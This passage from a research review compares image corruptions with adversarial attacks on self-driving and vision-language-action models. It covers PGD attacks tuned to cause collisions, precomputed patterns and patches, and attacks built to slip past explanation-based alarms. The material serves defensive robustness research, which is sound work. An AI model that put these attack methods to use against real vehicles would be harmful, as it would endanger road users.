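| 4.1 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 km/h | 0.9 m |
| 5.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.6 km/h | 1.1 m |
| 21.8 m | 2.7 m | 2.6 km/h | 4.7 m |

A deviation of 21.8 metres could take a car out of its lane if it were sideways, but the measure doesn't distinguish sideways movement from movement along the road. It also doesn't show whether the new path is worse. Under the heaviest noise, waypoints typically moved by about 2 metres, but the average error rose by only 0.30 metres, so many of the new paths must have been about as close to the recorded drive as the old ones.

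The 70.6% figure does not measure the share of dangerous plans. A tester could measure that share by counting the planned paths that leave the road, hit something or differ from the recorded drive by more than a set distance.

### Why do explanations and paths change together?

The main finding of *Lost in Fog* is that, across 15,968 corrupted runs, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a stable explanation is a useful sign of a reliable path, but they acknowledge that the link is a correlation and may not be causal.

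Corruption may hide something, such as the vehicle ahead, and so change both the model's explanation and its planned path. But both could also change by chance, even if the model perceives the scene equally well, because its wording is partly random. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), the part of the model that produces the path takes the explanation into account, so a different random choice of words could lead to a different path.

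Two later experiments suggest that the words alone have too little influence to explain most of the movement. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's explanation while keeping the random numbers fixed. Putting the model's own words back left the path exactly the same, so the replacement procedure did not itself change the plan. On an empty simulated road, they then inserted an explanation that told Alpamayo R1 to stop for a pedestrian or a car. This shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres on average. The researchers expect the text to have even less influence with real footage, because the simulated images are unlike its training data.

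Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used real footage from the same collection as *Lost in Fog*. Rewriting the model's explanation to state a different decision, such as moving right instead of left, moved its path by 0.48 metres per waypoint more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the camera images moved the path by 3.24 metres. In *Lost in Fog*, waypoints moved by about 2.7 metres when the explanation changed, much more than the 0.48-metre effect of rewriting the text would account for.

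Randomness could also affect the path directly. The path decoder starts from random numbers and refines them into a path. Resetting the seed before each run, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj did, does not rule this out. If the words and the path draw on one sequence of random numbers, a longer explanation uses up more of it and the decoder starts from different numbers, while an unchanged explanation leaves the starting numbers the same. The path would then shift most when the explanation changes, even if the model perceived the scene equally well both times.

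The results for the lightest noise fit this account. That noise had no significant effect on the average error, but it changed 18.1% of the explanations and moved 18.8% of the paths by more than 5 metres. These were mostly the same cases. Paths moved 12.8 times as far when the explanation changed as when it did not, compared with 2.7 times under the heaviest noise. Another possible explanation is that the model was already close to switching between two plans in some scenes, and slight noise was enough to make it switch.

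Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't report clean runs with several seeds, which would measure the chance variation in both the paths and the explanations. They also don't report runs that fix the decoder's starting numbers separately, which would show whether those numbers account for the link. Their results therefore don't establish how much of the movement came from poorer perception.

### Explanations that don't mention the bad image

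In one example from *Lost in Fog*, the model's explanation for the clean image was that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead. With heavy noise, the explanation became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." The model had apparently lost track of the vehicle, but its explanation didn't indicate that the camera view was poor.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that explanations of corrupted images were generally as confident as those of clean ones. They did not measure this by counting expressions of doubt or reporting the probabilities behind the words. The observation still matters for safety because a car that can't detect when its view is poor can't warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's cars.

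Confident mistakes also occur on images without added corruption. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to R1, in scenes that software had reconstructed from real drives. They judged 50 of them unreliable, and 43 of those relied on a claim that the images did not support. They chose the scenes for variety, so the share of unreliable explanations in everyday driving may differ. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) analysed 300 runs of R1 and reported that its explanations matched the scene 42.5% of the time.

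Changed explanations are an imperfect measure of harm, because if the explanation for the clean image was wrong, the changed one may be better. A stronger test would have people check both explanations against the original scene.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tested whether a change in the explanation could serve as an alarm. Across all eight corruptions, the alarm caught 65% of the paths that moved by more than 5 metres and went off for 10% of the others. It worked worst in the heaviest noise, where it missed 37% of the large movements and went off for 27% of the others. A car on the road could not use this alarm as tested, because it has no clean version of a foggy image to compare with the foggy one. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from consecutive frames instead, but did not test this.

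Yu and colleagues tested an alarm that does not need a clean copy of the image. It checks whether the planned path carries out the manoeuvre described in the explanation. The researchers first removed unreliable explanations by hand, leaving 100. People judged 26 of the corresponding paths inconsistent with the text, and 7 of those were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent paths. The automated check flagged most of the 7 unsafe, inconsistent paths, but it also raised many false alarms. The researchers did not test it on corrupted images.

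Such a check also has to account for the shape of the road. Manalu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo R1's explanation stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 59 of 121 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. But they judged the direction by where the path ended relative to the car's starting position. If a car moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend, its path still ends to the right. Some of the explanations counted as mismatches may therefore have correctly described what the car planned to do. Yu and colleagues' best check avoids this problem by measuring the path relative to the lane.

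### Filtering the images first

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also tried to repair the corrupted images before the model received them, using six simple treatments that included smoothing filters and JPEG compression. The average deviation was between 21 and 24 metres without treatment, and the treatments reduced it by only 0.3 to 0.7 metres. None of the reductions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They don't explain why the deviations without treatment were about twice the 10-metre average in the main experiment.

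The filters appeared to reduce large path deviations caused by the corruption but make small ones worse. Deviations above 30 metres fell by 9.8 metres, while those below 10 metres grew by 7.9 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore advise against filtering every image.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. If a path's deviation depends partly on random numbers, the largest deviations will tend to shrink in a second run and the smallest to grow, even if the filter has no effect. Repeating the unfiltered runs with another random seed would show how much of the difference the filters caused.

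### Corrupting the sensors of a real car

*Lost in Fog* never let a plan move a vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues did, using a Volkswagen Passat with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They collected 41 camera corruptions and 31 lidar corruptions from earlier work, added some simpler versions of their own, and tested them in three stages:

1. **Offline.** They corrupted a 128-second recording and measured how much the driving software's output changed.
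2. **On the car's computer.** They played recorded sensor data through the car's hardware to check that each corruption ran fast enough for live use.
3. **On the road.** They corrupted the live sensor data while the software drove the car.

The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the lane. The car drove at 20 km/h. In the camera tests, a small neural network with eight main layers turned each image directly into a steering command. In the lidar tests, separate components detected objects, planned a path around them and steered along it.

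The second stage left out some of the weather effects most relevant to driving because each camera corruption had to take less than 33 milliseconds per frame. Synthetic fog took 288 milliseconds and synthetic rain took 40, so the car never drove with either added to its camera images. Some detailed simulations of snow for lidar took more than 20 seconds per scan, so the researchers wrote faster approximations.

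On the road, they tried the strongest level of each corruption first and moved to weaker ones if the car failed. They counted contact with a stationary obstacle, such as a parked car, as a collision. The offline score below is the average squared change in the steering angle, in radians, so a higher number means a larger effect:

| Camera corruption | Offline score | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
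| Falling snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to start at levels 2 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at the strongest level |
| Histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness values | 0.65 | Finished at the strongest level, with very unsteady steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too sharply and failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | Steered too sharply and failed at levels 3 to 5 |
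| Pixelation | 0.10 | Failed at level 5 after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter, which keeps mainly fine detail | 0.10 | Collided at level 5 after 96% of the route |

### Why did mild offline errors lead to failures?

An average over thousands of frames can hide a few large shifts in the steering command. A change in white balance had an offline score of only 0.01, but in at least one frame it shifted the command by 1.07 radians, about a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel. Nearly every camera corruption caused a shift at least this large in some frame. On the road, a car may not recover from even one such shift.

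Small errors can also matter if they persist. Among the runs that finished, those with frosted-glass blur strayed furthest on average from the car's normal route, although the blur's offline score was low. Runs with histogram equalisation had the most unsteady steering, which would not have shown up in a test based only on finishing the route.

Lambertenghi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the offline error a camera corruption caused and the failure rate it caused on the road. They also ranked every combination of corruption and strength by each measure, and no combination was among the five worst on both. They conclude that offline results do not reliably identify the most harmful corruptions.

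The correlation supports the researchers' caution, but the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. They made 119 road runs in this stage, only about one per combination. With a single run, the failure rate must be either 0% or 100%, so dozens of combinations tie for the worst, and the researchers don't say how they chose five of them.

Offline testing looks better when each corruption is judged as a whole. Of the 36 corruptions that the car could run, six had an average offline error score above 1, and all six caused failures at levels 3, 4 and 5. Nine of the other 30 caused a failure at one or more levels. A high offline error score was therefore a good predictor of failures, but a low one did not show that a corruption was safe.

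The connection was weaker for lidar. The offline score was the share of objects the system still detected after corruption, and its correlation with failures was 0.40. Scattered noise left 96% of detections intact on average, but the car failed at all three noise strengths. One method of randomly removing laser points left only 74% intact, yet the car completed the route at the strongest level.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the timing of missed detections explains some of these failures. During the road runs, vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the list of detected objects. A detector can have a high average score and still miss a parked car just when the planner needs to avoid it. Repeated disappearances can also make the planner keep changing its path.

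These results come from one car on one street. The steering network had been trained on the same street, though in a different season, and was far smaller than the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1. Brief errors that made this network swerve might not affect a system that combines several frames. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about production cars, but the experiment does show that a network with a low average error offline can still fail on the road.

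### Does training on synthetic corruptions help in real weather?

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the steering network further. They made one corrupted copy of each training image, choosing the type and strength at random, and mixed the copies with the originals. They drove the original and retrained networks along the full street in ordinary conditions and in four kinds of real disturbance, with three runs of each:

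| Condition | Runs completed before retraining | Runs completed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the four difficult conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs, while the original completed 1 of 12. The researchers alternated between the two networks, which makes it less likely that a change in the weather explains the difference. The retrained network also stayed closer to the normal route in ordinary conditions, so the extra robustness did not make its driving there worse.

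This is encouraging evidence that synthetic corruptions can be useful even when they don't look exactly like real weather. It is more direct than a better score on a synthetic benchmark, because real mud and sunlight affected the camera before any software processed the image. In *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition that included driving models that answer questions about images, the most stable entries came from teams that trained on corrupted data and also taught their models to reason about the scene. The teams differed in other ways, so the competition can't show how much the corrupted data contributed.

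The street experiment does not show how well the training prepares a network for unfamiliar problems. The synthetic set already included raindrops, sun glare and splatter, which resemble three of the four real conditions. Only the wet road had no obvious counterpart, and there the number of completed runs rose from one to three. Some of the gain may also have come simply from training longer, because the original network received no extra training. Giving the original network the same amount of extra training on clean images would separate the two effects. Driving both networks on an unfamiliar street would show whether the improvement carries over to other roads.

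## What do attacks on driving models add?

Attacks on driving models can expose failures that corruption tests miss, because an attacker can search for image changes that push a planner towards a particular mistake, such as leaving the road. They also show that a faint change to an image can do as much harm as very strong noise. The best way to measure these differences is to run both tests on the same model. Two studies from 2026 allow a rough comparison for DiffusionDrive, a planner that refines 20 standard paths, scores them and picks the best.

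### DiffusionDrive under noise and under attack

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, studied a way of adjusting a model's parameters while it drives. As a baseline, they measured how planners without this adjustment cope with Gaussian noise at severity 5. DiffusionDrive's score on the NAVSIM benchmark fell from 88.0 to 78.1 out of 100. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked DiffusionDrive on the same benchmark. For each scenario, the score is

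$$\text{score}=100\times N\times R\times Q$$

N is 1 if the planned path avoids an at-fault collision and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. Q is a weighted average, between 0 and 1, of measures such as progress, comfort and time to collision. Causing a collision or leaving the drivable area therefore reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

| Change to the images | Score before and after | Relative drop | At-fault collisions | Road departures |
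|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 88 → 78 | 11% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 3.9% → 5.2% |
| PGD on the training loss | 91 → 77 | 16% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 2.0% → 6.7% |
| PGD on a loss that rewards bad driving | 91 → 37 | 60% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| Patch of random colours | 91 → 90 | 0.5% | 1.3% → 2.2% | 1.9% → 0.9% |
| Optimised patch | 91 → 79 | 13% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 1.9% → 1.2% |

The first row comes from Fang and colleagues and the others from Bouzidi and colleagues, and their set-ups don't match exactly. Fang's group used the officially released weights but did not specify which NAVSIM scenes they tested. Bouzidi's group used the first half of the benchmark's 136 test drives, in alphabetical order, and it is unclear whether they used the same weights. Bouzidi's group also altered only the front camera's images and included driving direction in their version of Q. The clean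 scores differ by about three points, so the drops of 11%, 13% and 16% are too close to rank, but the 60% drop is too large for these mismatches to explain.

Strong noise and the generic attack produced almost the same collision rate, but the noise changed the images much more. In ImageNet-C, severity-5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 97 steps out of 255. If Fang and colleagues used the same setting, a typical change to a pixel value was about 12 times the attack's limit of 8 steps.

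The tailored attack raised the share of paths that left the road by 30 percentage points, while noise raised it by only 1.3. An engineer who had tested only with noise would have had little reason to suspect that DiffusionDrive could so easily be made to output a path off the road.

### The attacker's goal matters more than the budget

The drop in score depended heavily on what the attack was trying to achieve. Bouzidi and colleagues ran four attacks on DiffusionDrive with the same budget and number of steps:

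| What the attack tried to do | Score (91 on clean images) |
|---|---|
| Make the image encoder's output as different as possible | 92 |
| Raise the training loss | 77 |
| Raise the loss used to train the path-refining stage | 60 |
| Make the path unsafe | 37 |

To explain the gap between the last two, the researchers compared each attack's gradient with the gradient of a separate loss that rewards collisions. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On two recorded drives, the tailored attack averaged 0.35 and 0.50, while the attack on the path-refining stage averaged about zero. The path-refining attack therefore mostly made the model less accurate without pushing it towards a crash.

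Increasing the budget helped much less. On a small sample of scenes, a different planner, GTRS-Aug, collided in 11% of cases with clean images. The tailored attack raised this to 30% with a budget of 2 steps and 51% with 8 steps, but only to 54% with 32 steps.

Corruption results depend on the tester's choices too. In Fang and colleagues' NAVSIM tests, seven planners scored between 87 and 91 on clean images. Severity-5 noise lowered one planner's score by 1 point and another's by 13.5. Snow did more harm than noise to a version of DiffusionDrive trained on another dataset, nuScenes. Its average path error was 0.57 metres on clean images, 0.77 in noise and 1.03 in snow. A fairer comparison with a worst-case attack might therefore use the most harmful corruption tested, which would narrow the gap.

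### One pattern for every frame

Computing a new change for every frame is too slow for live video, so Bouzidi and colleagues also computed a single pattern in advance and added it to every frame. On a smaller set of drives, the pattern raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%, compared with 44.3% when they computed a new change for each frame. An intruder would still need access to the camera feed, but would only have to add the stored pattern to each image.

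The optimised patch also needs no computation on the road. A patch of random colours hardly changed the score, so the effect came from the optimisation. However, the researchers optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive. The 13.6% collision rate therefore applies to footage the attacker already has, and a patch might do worse on a street the attacker has never filmed.

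Simple filters gave uneven protection. When the researchers smoothed the attacked images before passing them to DiffusionDrive, its score rose from 39 to 62, compared with 93 on clean images. The same filter raised the score of another planner, GTRS-DP, only from 20 to 21. The researchers apparently computed the attacks without accounting for the filters, so an attacker who included the smoothing in the gradient computation might do more damage.

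### Fog, darkness and attacks on the same perception models

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it reports both kinds of test on the same models. The models combine six camera views into a bird's-eye-view map that marks which areas contain vehicles. The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true vehicle regions divided by the total area they cover, as a percentage.

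RESBev is an add-on meant to repair these maps when the camera images are bad. It works in three steps:

1. It takes the model's internal map from the previous moment and the car's own movement, and predicts what the map should look like now.
2. It searches the map built from the current, damaged images for information that fits the prediction.
3. It adds that information to the prediction, with a learned setting that controls how much the current images count.

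The researchers trained RESBev on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two gradient-based attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD. They then tested it on these and on five disturbances that were absent from its training, including snow, darkness, noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. The table gives results for two of the four models, averaged over three strengths of each disturbance:

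| Disturbance | In RESBev's training? | LSS alone | LSS with RESBev | BEVFormer alone | BEVFormer with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Fog | Yes | 9.9 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 38.9 |
| Fast gradient sign | Yes | 10.3 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 38.8 |
| PGD | Yes | 9.2 | 31.5 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| Snow | No | 10.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 38.9 |
| Darkness | No | 8.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 |
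| Noise | No | 8.6 | 28.3 | 21.6 | 39.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | No | 8.8 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 39.7 |

Without the add-on, BEVFormer did worse under PGD and Carlini–Wagner than under any of the corruptions. LSS, an older model, did about equally badly under every attack and corruption, though darkness and noise lowered its score slightly more than any attack did. But the attacks changed the images far less. Their budgets were 1 to 4 steps out of 255 for the first two attacks and 4 to 16 for Carlini–Wagner, while the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 30% of the image's full range.

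RESBev raised LSS's average on the five unfamiliar disturbances from 9.2 to 28.8 and BEVFormer's from 24.6 to 39.5. These recoveries were about as large as those on the disturbances RESBev was trained on. A third model, SimpleBEV, recovered less completely, reaching 33.1 on the unfamiliar disturbances compared with 55.7 on clean images.

Some of these "unfamiliar" tests resemble disturbances in the training set. Carlini–Wagner uses gradients, as PGD does, and a failed camera is similar to a lost frame. Noise is the best test of generalisation, because nothing in the training set closely resembles it.

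The recovered scores are also very similar across disturbances, probably because RESBev relies heavily on memory. When the researchers removed the steps that use the current images, LSS still averaged 26.7 on the disturbances in the training set, compared with 29.0 for the full system. Most vehicles are in nearly the same place as a moment ago, so a prediction from the past scores well on average. But it can't include a car that has just pulled out of a side street, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. The full system can add such a car only if the car is still detectable in the damaged images. A separate score for newly visible vehicles would show how often RESBev misses them.

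The attack results also give a reason to doubt the robustness test. On LSS alone, the many-step PGD attack did more harm than the one-step attack, as expected. With RESBev added, the one-step attack did more harm, lowering the score to 28.4, compared with 31.5 under PGD. Athalye and colleagues listed this pattern among the symptoms of an unsound robustness test. It could have happened because the RESBev researchers computed the attacks on the original model and then passed the altered images to the repaired one, but their description of the attacks does not settle whether they did. Until someone attacks the complete system using its own gradients, the recovered scores are weak evidence that RESBev would withstand an attacker who knows it is there.

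### Is it enough to attack some of the frames?

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in closed loop on two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both models combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks changed only the camera images. The simulator ran at 20 frames a second, and the researchers attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh (about twice a second).

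The attacker had no access to the driving models. The three attacks were:

- **Blur.** Sound waves can disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The researchers imitated this by blurring the images.
- **Ghost objects.** Small pixel changes, computed without the target model, are meant to make a detector report objects that aren't there.
- **Coloured stripes.** Electromagnetic interference can distort an image on its way from the sensor. The researchers added the stripes with software.

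The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

| Attack | Model | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Transfuser | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Blur | Interfuser | 74 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
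| Ghost objects, budget of 8 | Transfuser | 100 | 5.4 | 22 | 60 |
| Ghost objects, budget of 8 | Interfuser | 74 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Stripes, strongest setting | Transfuser | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 22 |
| Stripes, strongest setting | Interfuser | 74 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

The blur results suggest that an attack can cause collisions without altering every frame. Transfuser had no collisions without an attack, two when every eleventh frame was blurred, three when every fourth frame was blurred, and eleven when all frames were blurred. An alarm triggered only by several bad frames in a row would miss the sparser attacks.

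However, all the results come from one 1,130-metre route, and a few chance events can change a score substantially. Transfuser's score of 60 under the ghost-object attack was due to a single collision. It drove perfectly with stripes on every fourth frame but scored only 22 with stripes on every eleventh. Interfuser got its best score, 100, under attack, because it drove so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect of the stripes depends on whether they cover something important at a critical moment. Repeated runs on several routes would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

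Two of the three attacks, blur and stripes, are also corruptions in the sense used here, because they follow fixed recipes and the researchers did not search for versions that would hurt a particular model. They count as attacks because a person could cause them deliberately and choose when. Even without such a search, blur on every frame was the most damaging setting for Interfuser and, by a small margin, for Transfuser.

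Fang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests of five driving models on ten simulated routes with severity-5 noise. SparseDriveV2's driving score fell from 83 to 41, and the share of its routes with a collision rose from 20% to 80%. Another model's score fell by only about two points. Ten routes are too few to estimate rates precisely, but ordinary noise clearly can cause crashes even when no one searches for a harmful perturbation.

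### Speckle against an optimised patch

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on a simulated robot arm with four groups of tasks, such as putting groceries in a basket. An optimised patch attached to the arm made the robot fail every time. A patch made to look like an object in the scene caused failure in 75% of attempts on average. Gaussian noise led to an average failure rate of 48%, but salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, led to 85%.

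A plain corruption can therefore do nearly as much harm as an optimised attack, and it did more harm than one of the attacks tested. The exact gaps are uncertain because the researchers ran each task only five times and gave no matching failure rates for clean images. The average for Gaussian noise also covers a wide range, from 19% in one group of tasks to 87% in another. If the robot often failed the harder tasks without noise, the noise caused only some of those failures.

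### Would an alarm tested on corruptions catch an attack?

A driving system could limit the damage from bad images if it recognised them in time. One proposed warning sign is a change in the model's written explanation. In *Lost in Fog*, such changes often accompanied large changes in the planned path. But a November 2026 study of Alpamayo found optimised images that change the planned path without changing the written explanation.

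An attacker can search for image changes that avoid setting off an alarm, whereas corruptions are applied without regard to the alarm. If an alarm misses only 1% of the image changes that make a path dangerous, it will score well when a tester draws such changes at random. An attacker needs to find only one of the changes it misses.

Sahu and colleagues' tests of attack detectors show that evaluating a detector on only one kind of image change can be misleading. One detector looked for unusual images without learning what the attacks looked like. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, it scored 1.0 on blur but 0.5 on the fainter ghost-object attack.

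The researchers' detector, AD², compares overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test examples, which came from a different route than the training examples. But the researchers had trained it on examples of the same three attacks, and they assumed that the attacker did not know about it. They argue that evading it with sound waves or electromagnetic interference would be difficult because both are hard to control precisely. That argument doesn't apply to the ghost-object attack, in which an intruder edits pixels directly and so has precise control.

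A warning signal validated only on corruptions has therefore not been shown to work against an adversary. It may still be useful in fog or when a lens is dirty, since nobody is trying to evade it in those cases. To test it against an adversary, an engineer would need attacks that count as successful only if they make the path unsafe without triggering the warning.

### How much access did the attacks need?

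Blur, which requires no access to the model, cut Transfuser's score to almost zero. In Bouzidi and colleagues' main tests, the attacker had the planner's weights, and every attack except the patch also required editing the digital image stream. These tests therefore provide little evidence of what an outsider could do to these planners. A fixed pattern had almost no effect when the researchers transferred it between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners.

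Transfer worked slightly better between related planners. A pattern computed on GTRS-DP lowered the score of GTRS-Dense from 86 to 78, while one computed on GTRS-Dense itself lowered it to 57. The two planners use the same type of image encoder and prepare images in the same way, which may explain the partial success. An attacker might therefore do better if a manufacturer built its system on a publicly available encoder. Transfer attacks designed for driving vision-language models have had larger effects, so the failure of this pattern doesn't mean others would fail.

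The collision rates are not crash rates for real cars either, because NAVSIM follows one plan to the end, while a car replans continually and may recover if the next image is clean. Bouzidi and colleagues also recommend a separate safety check that rejects paths that would hit something or leave the road, but they did not test one. Such a check would help most if it located obstacles with lidar or radar, because an attack on the camera images could hide a vehicle from a check that used the same images.
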